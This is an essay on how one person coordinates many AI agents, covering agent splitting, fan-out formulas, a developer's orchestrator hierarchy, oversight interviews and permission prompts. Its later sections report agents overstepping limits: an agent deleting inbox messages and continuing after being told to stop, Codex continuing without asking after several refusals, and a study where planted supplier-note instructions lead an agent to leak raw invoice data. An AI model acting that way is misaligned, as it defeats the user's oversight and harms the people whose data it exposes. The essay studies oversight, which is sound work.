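# One person coordinating many AI agents: how the work changes from a personal workflow to public infrastructure

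## The work of coordinating several AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn of the loop, the model reads its input text and chooses an action, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text for the next turn. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or stops with a question for a person.

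One person can run several of these loops at once, and some groups of people direct thousands. The coordinator is the person who sets the goals, divides the work among the agents and is responsible for the result. A coordinator can hand part of that job to an orchestrator, an agent that starts other agents (subagents), instructs them and follows their progress.

Much of the awkwardness of this work comes from the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Beyond its training, an agent has only that text to work from. Search results, files and the agent's own notes accumulate there as it works, and quality declines well before the window is full. In 2025, Anthropic described this decline, which engineers call "context rot", as gradual, with less precise retrieval and weaker reasoning over long stretches of text. One cause, according to The Decoder's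 *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, is that the model relates every token (a word or a piece of one) to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relations.

### Why people split work among agents

The obvious reason to use several agents is speed. Three agents can search three archives while a single agent would still be searching the first. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the research and subagents search in parallel. But splitting a task does not guarantee that the parts run at the same time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared coding agents on long tasks. OpenAI's Codex delegated early and often, but in many runs it never had several subagents working at once. Anthropic's Claude Code began delegating later, but its subagents overlapped for a median of more than half of the run.

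Separate context windows are another reason to use several agents, and perhaps a better one. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a customer's whole order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs, so the rest never enters the main agent's window. Agents can also differ in skill, since each can have its own instructions, tools and underlying model. A coordinator might put an expensive model in charge and leave routine parts to a cheaper one.

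The benefit of coordinating several agents is less clear than the popularity of the practice suggests. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs from a specification, either alone or with permission to delegate to as many as 20 subagents at once. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the program passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. The gain was larger on some hard tasks, and part of it seems to come from fresh context windows, but a single agent can get that benefit by restarting. One that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept resuming the old conversation.

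A program is hard to divide among several agents because its modules depend on one another. Anthropic also found that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do.

### Four jobs in one small report

Suppose a town council wants a ten-page report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and the official responsible has three agents to prepare it. The official has four jobs: dividing the work, synchronising the agents, verifying their work, and deciding what happens next.

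The coordinator divides the work among three agents. One collects costs, another surveys how towns of similar size have fared, and the third writes the text and draws the charts. The writing agent cannot finish before the other two, which limits the time saved. Then the survey agent finds that small towns publish little about their buses and large cities publish a great deal. It adds one large city for comparison, then another, and an hour later most of its notes are about cities fifty times the size of the town. Although no single step was unreasonable, the agent has drifted, meaning that its goals, assumptions or output have gradually departed from what the coordinator asked for. Context rot probably makes drift more likely, since the original request becomes a few lines among thousands.

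Synchronisation means keeping agents that work at the same time consistent about who does what and what has changed. The cost agent first assumes that a bus lasts twelve years and saves a table on that basis. The writing agent copies the table and starts on its charts. Meanwhile, the cost agent finds a better figure, fifteen years, and updates the file. The writing agent then overwrites the update with its own tidied copy of the old table, so the report uses the worse figure. The same problem can arise in real tools. Codex subagents, as Lyu and colleagues describe them, work on the same files but keep separate conversations, so one agent can find a file changed with no explanation.

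*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run several coding sessions at once, most often three. Their main complaints included conflicting edits and lost context. To address these problems, they isolated each session's work from the others and kept logs so they could recover what had happened.

Verification is establishing that an output is correct and is what the coordinator asked for. A person, a test, a proof checker or another model can do it. In the bus report, the cost agent took its price from a web page that quotes the vehicle without its battery, so every number calculated from it is wrong too. Checking the report against itself doesn't reveal the error, because the totals add up and the table, charts and text all agree. The writing agent received the price but never saw the page, so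 the error goes unnoticed until somebody opens the source.

Agents check their own work, but they often stop too soon. Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the hard task of rebuilding a database tool, and it finished with 47% of the hidden tests passing. With subagents it reached 77%. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own raised its score to 75%, at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol, two generations later, reached 88% alone. Better models and better instructions therefore both reduce the problem, at least when the agent has a working original to compare with, which it doesn't when writing a report on buses.

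The last job is deciding what happens next. The official can send the survey agent back to the small towns or accept the wider survey. The official must also get the price corrected before the writing agent redraws its charts, so that it doesn't have to redraw them twice, and must decide when the report is good enough. All of this is meta-work, which means setting up, instructing, monitoring and checking agents instead of doing the task itself, in this case writing about buses.

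Long and colleagues identified five practices from their interviews: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging (choosing which agent to attend to first). The list does not include checking the finished work as a separate practice, and their experiment suggests that this matters. They built a tool to support the five practices and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. Throughput rose by 63%, and at peak the developers supervised one more agent on average. Neither their sense of control nor their own estimate of how well they redirected the agents improved significantly. Oversight is a person's ability to know what agents are doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time, and the tool seems to have helped mostly with knowing what the agents were doing.

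### How many agents one person can direct

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before language models could use tools. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure they called fan-out, the number of robots that one user can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on two lengths of time.

- Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below a level set in advance.
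- Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the machine and bring its performance back up to that level.

The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The numerator is the length of one full cycle of a machine's work. Fan-out is that length divided by the time the machine needs the person's attention in each cycle. If an agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, its cycle lasts 24 minutes and the fan-out is 24 / 4 = 6. While the agent runs alone, the coordinator has time for five others.

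A more capable agent might run alone for 120 minutes but leave work that takes 30 minutes to review. Its fan-out would be 150 / 30, or 5. An agent that runs alone for longer does not by itself let one person direct more agents, because review time can grow faster than run time. To keep the fan-out at 6, the coordinator would have to review two hours of an agent's output in 24 minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich anticipated this. They wrote that a robot given orders in formal logic might work unattended for a long time, but the effort of writing the orders could cancel the gain. They also pointed out that anyone can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down. A high fan-out therefore doesn't prove that more work gets done.

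The first experiments used simulated robots. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had people search a maze for ten targets with 18 robots available, and counted how many robots were active on average. The average was about 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle. It rose to 5.1 with robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, and to 9.1 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. It fell to 0.9 with the simplest robots running at high speed, which means that people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

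Later literature often reduces these experiments to one number. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, credit Olsen and Wood with a plateau of about eight robots, after which extra robots brought diminishing returns. The 2004 measurements do not really show this, because Olsen and Wood drew a plateau to illustrate the idea, and their measured averages vary about tenfold with the robot and the maze. Becker and colleagues add that the plateau depends heavily on the task, which fits the data better than the number eight.

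The range of eight to twelve has firmer support, though from a particular kind of work. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Participants steered the robots and searched the camera pictures for victims. Performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout. They considered this consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct control. Because the study tested only three team sizes, the best number for that task could lie anywhere between four and twelve.

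These figures don't apply directly to AI agents. A simple robot stops when it needs help, so anyone watching can see the problem, but the survey agent in the bus example kept producing fluent notes long after it had strayed from the question. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar case in which a robot moves quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. With such a machine, the coordinator can find out that the neglect time is over only by checking, which takes interaction time.

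### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the person responds the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected for this by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Machines wait when several requests arrive together, and also when the person has not noticed a request. For the agent that runs for 20 minutes and needs 4 minutes of attention, an average wait of 4 minutes cuts the fan-out from 6 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation in which one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because the operator had not noticed some requests. Even with highly automated aircraft, which needed the operator only in exceptional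 cases, the prediction fell by 36%. The developers in the Microsoft interviews also missed the moment when a session stalled or needed an answer.

Switching between machines also takes time, because the person has to recall what the next one was doing and what had gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Switching takes longer as the number of machines grows, so interaction time isn't constant, although the worked examples assume it is. Olsen and Wood's data contain slight evidence of this. When they made one type of robot faster, people kept fewer of them going, and the computed effort per interaction fell from 3.5 to 2.5.

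The formula also treats the machines as independent, but in many tasks they depend on each other. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to alternate between them to keep the box straight and can neglect neither. The agents on the bus report depend on each other less, but when the cost agent corrects a price, the writing agent still has more work to do, and so does the official who has to check both.

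Taranta and colleagues let one operator direct far more than twelve machines by having that person choose tactics for groups of vehicles. Software turned each tactic into orders for single vehicles, much as an orchestrator does for AI agents. In a field experiment in November 2021, one person directed 174 vehicles this way, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator depended on a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who watched for faults in individual machines, and a field crew that launched and recovered them.

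## One developer directing up to twenty coding agents

Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, a company that makes Mac apps, and has agents program the apps and help with customer support and marketing. Groth's *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026) describes how this arrangement grew in about two months from separate conversations into a small hierarchy of agents.

### Carrying messages by hand

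At first Groth kept several conversations, or threads, open with coding agents. On a normal day one agent fixed a bug, another built a feature, another worked on the website and another helped with marketing. The agents could not see each other. When a customer reported a bug, Groth read the report in the support thread and pasted it into a new coding thread. Groth also had to remember which agent was changing which part of the code, so that no two did overlapping work. Each thread lost context as it went on.

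Little of this work required a programmer's judgement. The developer was synchronising the agents by hand, which gets harder faster than the number of agents grows. Four agents form six pairs that might conflict, and twelve form 66.

### An orchestrator that does not build

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Codex app gained a function that lets one thread start other threads and send them messages. At the end of August, Groth began to use it to put one agent in charge of each project. The rules were short:

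- The orchestrator does not build anything. It opens a visible thread for each piece of work and coordinates those threads.
- Each thread's title starts with a symbol for its purpose, such as a bug or a magnifying glass, so that Groth can scan the list.
- A coloured dot in the title shows whether the thread needs a person. Green means that a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) is ready for a decision, yellow that the agent needs an answer, and red that it is stuck.
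- Threads report questions and follow-up work to the orchestrator, which raises them with Groth in a single conversation. It also keeps a pinned list of current priorities on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

The ban on building probably matters because an orchestrator that also wrote code would soon have more text in its context window about one bug than about the project.

Groth used this setup in Codex for about a month but still often went into individual threads, because the orchestrator didn't manage them well enough. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Groth moved the same setup to Claude Code. The new model followed up with the other agents, kept the priorities in order and reported back on matters that needed a person. Groth credits the model for the improvement, since the rules had hardly changed. Groth did drop the coloured dots, because the Claude app already shows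 each thread's state.

By October the hierarchy had another level. Groth now divides the work into "lanes", each with its own priorities and its own orchestrator. A lane can span several code repositories. The Platform lane covers the servers, the admin tool and the web store because they share priorities and release rules. Each lane's orchestrator assigns work to "owners", agents each responsible for one outcome, such as a repaired feature. Another orchestrator above the lanes routes new work, follows up on stalled tasks and sends Groth a digest every morning. Other agents review crash reports or new wallpaper submissions on a schedule.

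Groth is left with "taste, direction, money", according to the diagram that accompanies the account. The agents keep a list called "Needs Oskar", and Groth's decisions go back down through the orchestrators. Code takes a different route, in which a fresh agent reviews each pull request and the change enters the main version once cleared.

Backdrop, one of the apps, had 363 commits (saved sets of changes) from January to early September. In the two weeks to mid-October it had 2,028, more than in the previous five years. Part of the increase comes from Groth committing more often, since he used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. Pull requests are a somewhat better measure, and Backdrop merged 478 of them in those two weeks. Sensei, another app, merged 662 in five days. That is one every four and a half minutes in a ten-hour day, for one app among several lanes. Nobody can read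 code carefully at that rate, so agents and tests must do most of the checking. The counts also measure only activity, since a merged change can still be a bad one.

### Separate copies and written tasks

Most of the tools that make this possible are older than the agents. Git, which most developers use to record versions of their code, can create several working folders, called worktrees, from one repository. Each worktree has its own copy of the files and its own branch, a line of changes kept separate from the main version. Groth gives every owner a worktree, so two agents can edit the same file without seeing each other's half-finished work. In the bus report, worktrees would have stopped the writing agent from overwriting the cost agent's new table. The two tables would still have disagreed, and someone would have had to choose between them when merging the branches.

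Some heavy users don't use worktrees. *Just Talk To It* describes how Peter Steinberger runs three to eight agents at once, most of them in the same folder, on an app of about 300,000 lines. Each agent commits only the files it edited. Steinberger can then click through one running copy of the app and try several changes together, which would be slower with a separate copy for each branch. The method depends on estimating beforehand how many files a change will touch. Agents can make many small changes side by side, but several large ones at once would be hard to separate and undo. When an agent takes longer than expected, Steinberger interrupts it and asks for its status.

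A written task description tells an agent what to do without a conversation. In Groth's system it is a GitHub issue, an entry in the project's public or private to-do list, which the diagram labels "the mandate". *Symphonika* (2026) introduces a similar orchestrator, built by Paulo Matos, that picks up issues, runs an agent on each in a separate workspace and follows it through a set workflow. *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (2026), by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes how the company Warp sorts each incoming issue into one of four states: ready to implement, ready to specify, in need of information, or waiting. The label starts the next agent. Because agents pick up only issues labeled "ready", Osmani points out, a person can also set an idea aside without rejecting it for good.

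A good description includes acceptance tests, which are checks agreed before the work starts to show whether the result is what the coordinator wanted. For the bus report, one test might be that every price includes the battery. Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline* describes an agent that reads the task together with its checklist of acceptance criteria and the linked design drawings. Early on, the agent worked from memory and got the icons, colours and line widths wrong. A standing instruction to open the drawing before building any component cut the rounds of interface corrections by about 80%.

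Thorsten Ball, who works on the coding agent Amp, requires the agent to supply "irrefutable proof" that a change works, according to *Joy & Curiosity #95*. This may be a narrated video showing frame by frame that a timing fault is gone. Ball then makes spot checks and looks at the architecture, without reading every line. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent that wrote the change also chooses what the proof demonstrates.

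### Review and merging

Agents can catch many errors before a person looks. In the Tech Trenches workflow, an agent first writes a plan and may not edit anything else. Two subagents then criticise the plan, one for architecture and security and the other for coding conventions. On the redesign of a chat feature, they found eight problems, and a second pass that started afresh found four more. The developer then reads the plan and usually finds something still missing. One working session produced 17 pull requests and needed 32 corrections after the code was written, but none of the errors reached users as a bug.

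Chambers's *Orchestrated builds* describes three layers of review before the human reviewer. A manager agent checks each piece of work as it comes in, and Codex also checks it. The orchestrator then examines the whole round independently and decides "ship" or "fix". A separate review tool checks the code before the merge.

The agents' separate copies eventually have to be merged. In a pattern described by the developer lexler, an orchestrator watches the background agents, merges each finished branch, resolves any conflict, runs the tests and goes back to waiting. A conflict arises when two branches have changed the same lines. Resolving it means deciding which change to keep, which takes some knowledge of why each was made. *Notes on Agentic Engineering* (Amirkhani, 2026) describes a May 2026 case in which that knowledge was missing. Hossein Amirkhani was updating a branch of 14 commits,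 with an agent's help, to a main version that had moved on by 356. A "take ours" policy, which keeps one side of a conflict and discards the other, silently overwrote the pull requests of five coworkers.

The human review at the end can be cursory. Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* describes how its writer asked an agent to delete a failed experiment, glanced at the resulting pull request and approved it. The task took five minutes of the writer's time and cost $1.32. The approval met the company's rule that a person must review each change, although the writer admits to barely looking at the code. That may be a sensible amount of attention for deleting an experiment, but the same approval would have satisfied the rule for a riskier change.

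### How experienced developers oversee agents

These accounts come from people who chose to publish their methods, and enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Interviews give a somewhat more sober picture. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. Twelve worked at the same large company as the researchers, who are at Microsoft. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight work:

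- **A priori control** means setting limits before giving the agent a task. Examples are a list of things it may never delete and a file that explains the project. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, and others left the default settings alone.
- **Co-planning** means working out the approach with the agent. Developers drafted plans together with it, split tasks into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.
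- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent as it works and stepping in. The developers rarely did it. When they noticed trouble, it was often from an indirect sign such as an unusually long run.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the finished work. The developers talked about this the most.

Half of the items on the list come before the agent starts, which fits Groth's rules and the Tech Trenches plans. Developers put effort into planning largely to save effort in review. Review is hard because they understand the agent's code less well than code they wrote themselves. An agent asked to fix one thing may also change others, so the developer has to read everything again.

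The developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because there was too much work for anyone to check in full. But the shortcuts can fail together. If a plan omits a requirement, the agent may follow the plan, write tests that match it, and summarise the result accurately, and the requirement will still be missing.

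One developer avoided the shortcuts in serious projects and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

The interviews are more than a year old, and the participants gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small tasks are why participants could do without monitoring. Groth's owners take on whole outcomes, so the finding may not apply to them.

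### Where people set their own limit

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, starts parallel agents less often than he used to. "It's only so much my mind can review," he told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who quotes him in *New trend*. According to the same piece, Willison can review and land only one significant change at a time, but he runs other agents alongside it on research and maintenance, which add little to the mental load. Orosz had heard of parallel agents working well only for senior engineers, who are already used to reviewing several colleagues' work between interruptions.

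In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) argues that review has become the limit because agents have made writing code faster than reviewing it. Writing used to take longer, which limited how many changes came in for review. Ronacher's example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, which had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February 2026. The programmer Mario Zechner, quoted by Willison (2026), recommends that developers cap the code their agents produce each day at the amount they can review.

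Julien Danjou, who runs a company, uses between five and twenty agents on a busy day. Hardly any of their work is programming. They draft marketing copy, prepare sales follow-ups, and work on personnel policies. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou reports managing about half a dozen agents on a good day but being "underwater by noon" with fifteen. With too many agents, Danjou forgets what one was doing, stops reviewing properly, thinks less deeply about the most important decisions, and gets exhausted from switching between them.

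Danjou's agents finish in a couple of minutes and come back for a decision. By the fan-out formula, if each agent runs for two minutes, a coordinator has 24 seconds per decision with six agents and about six seconds with twenty. Danjou finds that long mechanical jobs, which need attention far less often, scale well. For other jobs, the most useful remedy has been letting several agents finish and then reviewing all their work in one sitting. Danjou sometimes runs a single agent for serious thinking.

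Steinberger reached between five and ten agents, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, well above the three sessions usual in the Microsoft interviews, but by then discussions of architecture had replaced code review. This makes personal limits hard to compare, because someone who reads every change will stop at a lower number of agents than someone who reads almost none, even if both have the same capacity for attention.

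### The "brain fry" survey

Groth quotes another developer who runs up to ten agents and finishes the day with a "fried" brain. In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about this kind of fatigue. They asked whether the workers had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Julie Bedard and five colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review*, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026).

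The share of workers reporting AI "brain fry" was highest in marketing, at about 26%. For software developers, Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds* gives 17% and ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives 18%. Oversight was the most tiring way of using AI, and workers whose tools needed close monitoring reported 19% more information overload. People's ratings of their own productivity rose with each added AI tool up to three, then dipped.

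Respondents who reported brain fry scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they made major errors, according to Search Engine Journal. Both the fatigue and the errors were self-reported at a single point in time, so the difference doesn't show that one caused the other. A heavy workload could cause both. The question also asks about fatigue from AI, so anyone who says yes has already blamed AI for it. The dip appears after three tools of any kind, so it can't serve as a limit on the number of agents.

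Workers who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Gabriella Kellerman, a co-author of the study, told UNLEASH in *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) that people cannot make an infinite number of decisions in a day. If making decisions is what tires people, agents that take over the dull parts of a job can make it both more pleasant and more tiring. A later BCG survey of 11,749 white-collar employees in 14 countries points the same way. *AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) describes the survey's "joy paradox", in which AI improves people's experience of work but makes it more mentally demanding.

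### Can models do the organising?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to design organisations of agents much as they design companies. Mollick withdrew that prediction in the newsletter One Useful Thing in October 2026, citing the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods with more computing power tend to overtake elaborate rules written by people. Developers once wrote long templates to lead a model through a task, until newer models planned the steps themselves. Mollick now thinks the same is happening to the division of labour. Codex started three agents without being told to when asked to brainstorm a post from many angles, and thirteen when Mollick sketched three teams in a few sentences.

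Mollick's explanation is that much of management exists because people have their own goals, keep information to themselves and need time and effort to communicate. Agents don't seek promotion or guard their territory, so in his view groups of them need less management.

Groth's experience supports much of this. The same rules worked only fairly well with one model and very well with the next, as one would expect if the skill lies in the model. Anthropic had by then built a similar arrangement into Claude Code, with one thread coordinating others, so a person directing agents no longer has to invent it. But Groth still divided the work into lanes and decided what counts as an outcome. Mollick also questions how well self-organising agents will handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time, and expects people to keep guiding them.

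The evidence for handing agents the job of judging work is weaker than the evidence for letting them organise it. The Tech Trenches developer still finds gaps in most plans after the reviewing agents have approved them. Danjou's hardest decisions are about product and positioning, and faster agents only make those decisions come up sooner. Groth complained of being the bottleneck when all the messages went by copy and paste, and still claims to be the bottleneck with a hierarchy of orchestrators in place, though the delay now comes from making decisions instead of carrying messages.

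Carrying messages also had a side benefit, because someone who pastes a bug report from one thread into another has at least read it. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, some developers felt less familiar with the code once a tool took over the tracking they used to do themselves. An orchestrator takes over more than tracking, because it also decides which questions are worth a person's time. Groth would be interrupted all day again if it passed on too many, but if it passed on too few, agents would settle matters of taste or direction themselves. Groth couldn't tell from a short morning digest whether this had happened or there had been little to decide.

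## Approving what an agent does, one request at a time

Groth mostly sees the decisions that an orchestrator has passed on, but Claude Code, which runs Groth's agents, can also ask a person to approve individual actions. By default, it pauses before running a command or changing a file and sends the user an approval request, which they can allow or refuse. The request can stop a mistake before it does any damage, which a review of the finished code cannot do, but only if the user recognises the mistake.

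### How an approval request works

The model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a folder. Ordinary software around the model checks the action against a list of rules before it runs. Actions that change nothing, such as searching a file, usually run without approval. For the rest, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits. If the user allows it, the software carries it out and adds the result to the agent's context window. If the user refuses, the software adds the refusal instead, and the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task.

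A refusal blocks one action but leaves the agent's plan intact. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Users can also switch modes in the middle of a session. The modes that Anthropic documents range from manual approval, through automatic acceptance of file edits, to skipping permission prompts. Users can also write standing rules that always allow or always forbid certain commands. The software enforces these rules whatever the model does, whereas an instruction in the model's prompt, as Anthropic points out, only influences what the model tries. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*,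 describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and kept going after being told to stop.

### What a person needs to know to answer well

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule. To see that, the user has to remember the rule and know exactly what the file contains and how the agent made it.

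Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

The user's own wording can be the problem too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Deciding whether to approve that deletion takes some knowledge of Git and of what the user can undo.

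Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
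| The details, the user's original rule and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than usual, since judging requests was their only job and half of the requests were unsafe.

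### A hundred requests an hour

Suppose one person coordinates 50 agents, and each agent makes 20 tool calls an hour. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running one command. If 10% of those 1,000 hourly calls need approval, the coordinator gets 100 requests an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each if they do nothing else.

Going by the times in the table, a coordinator who read the full log would fall behind, and one who used the rearranged display would just about keep up. One who read the short description would have more than half the hour free, but people shown that description approved most of the unsafe requests. These times are also too low, because they leave out the switching and waiting that lower fan-out.

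Twenty calls an hour is also a low estimate. In a typical Claude Code session, each user prompt sets off about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). At that rate, two prompts an hour would produce twenty calls.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because careful users would also accept nearly every request if nearly every request was fine.

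Users' own accounts are better evidence. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that reading everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers that software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals may be learning from approvals given out of fatigue.

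People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required. People who had to rule on every action approved those seven 40% of the time, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the seven were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But about a third let the assistant read private messages, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

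The session took about 11 minutes, so long-term fatigue can hardly explain these approvals. The participants may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or they may simply have liked the extras.

Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have ruled actions out with "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, so fewer interruptions did not lead them to check requests more closely.

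Developers who review code carefully don't reliably take the same care when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to mean much. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without a close look, even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much each person used agents.

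### What Claude Code's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it analysed only individual tool calls from the API.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, which is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1%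 of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

On the public API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude estimated these figures from the context of each call. It sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this, since someone who approves every step can refuse one and rarely needs to interrupt. A less comforting reading is that many experienced users have stopped checking what the agent does, and that a few more interruptions don't make up for the missing approvals. The Decoder leaned toward this reading, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

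The data don't show how closely experienced users supervise their agents. These users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, but an uninterrupted turn leaves the same record whether the user watched closely and was satisfied or wasn't watching at all. Anthropic's other explanations are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting, since everyone started with manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up earlier. An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake, either. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

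Anthropic's later study, published in June and based on about 400,000 sessions, raises a doubt about counting by turn, though it doesn't update either rate. Each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of the tool differ in the same way, interrupting 5% of five-action turns comes to one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% of twelve-action turns comes to one per 133, so interruptions would have become rarer relative to the work done. That is a big assumption, because knowing a subject is not the same as knowing Claude Code.

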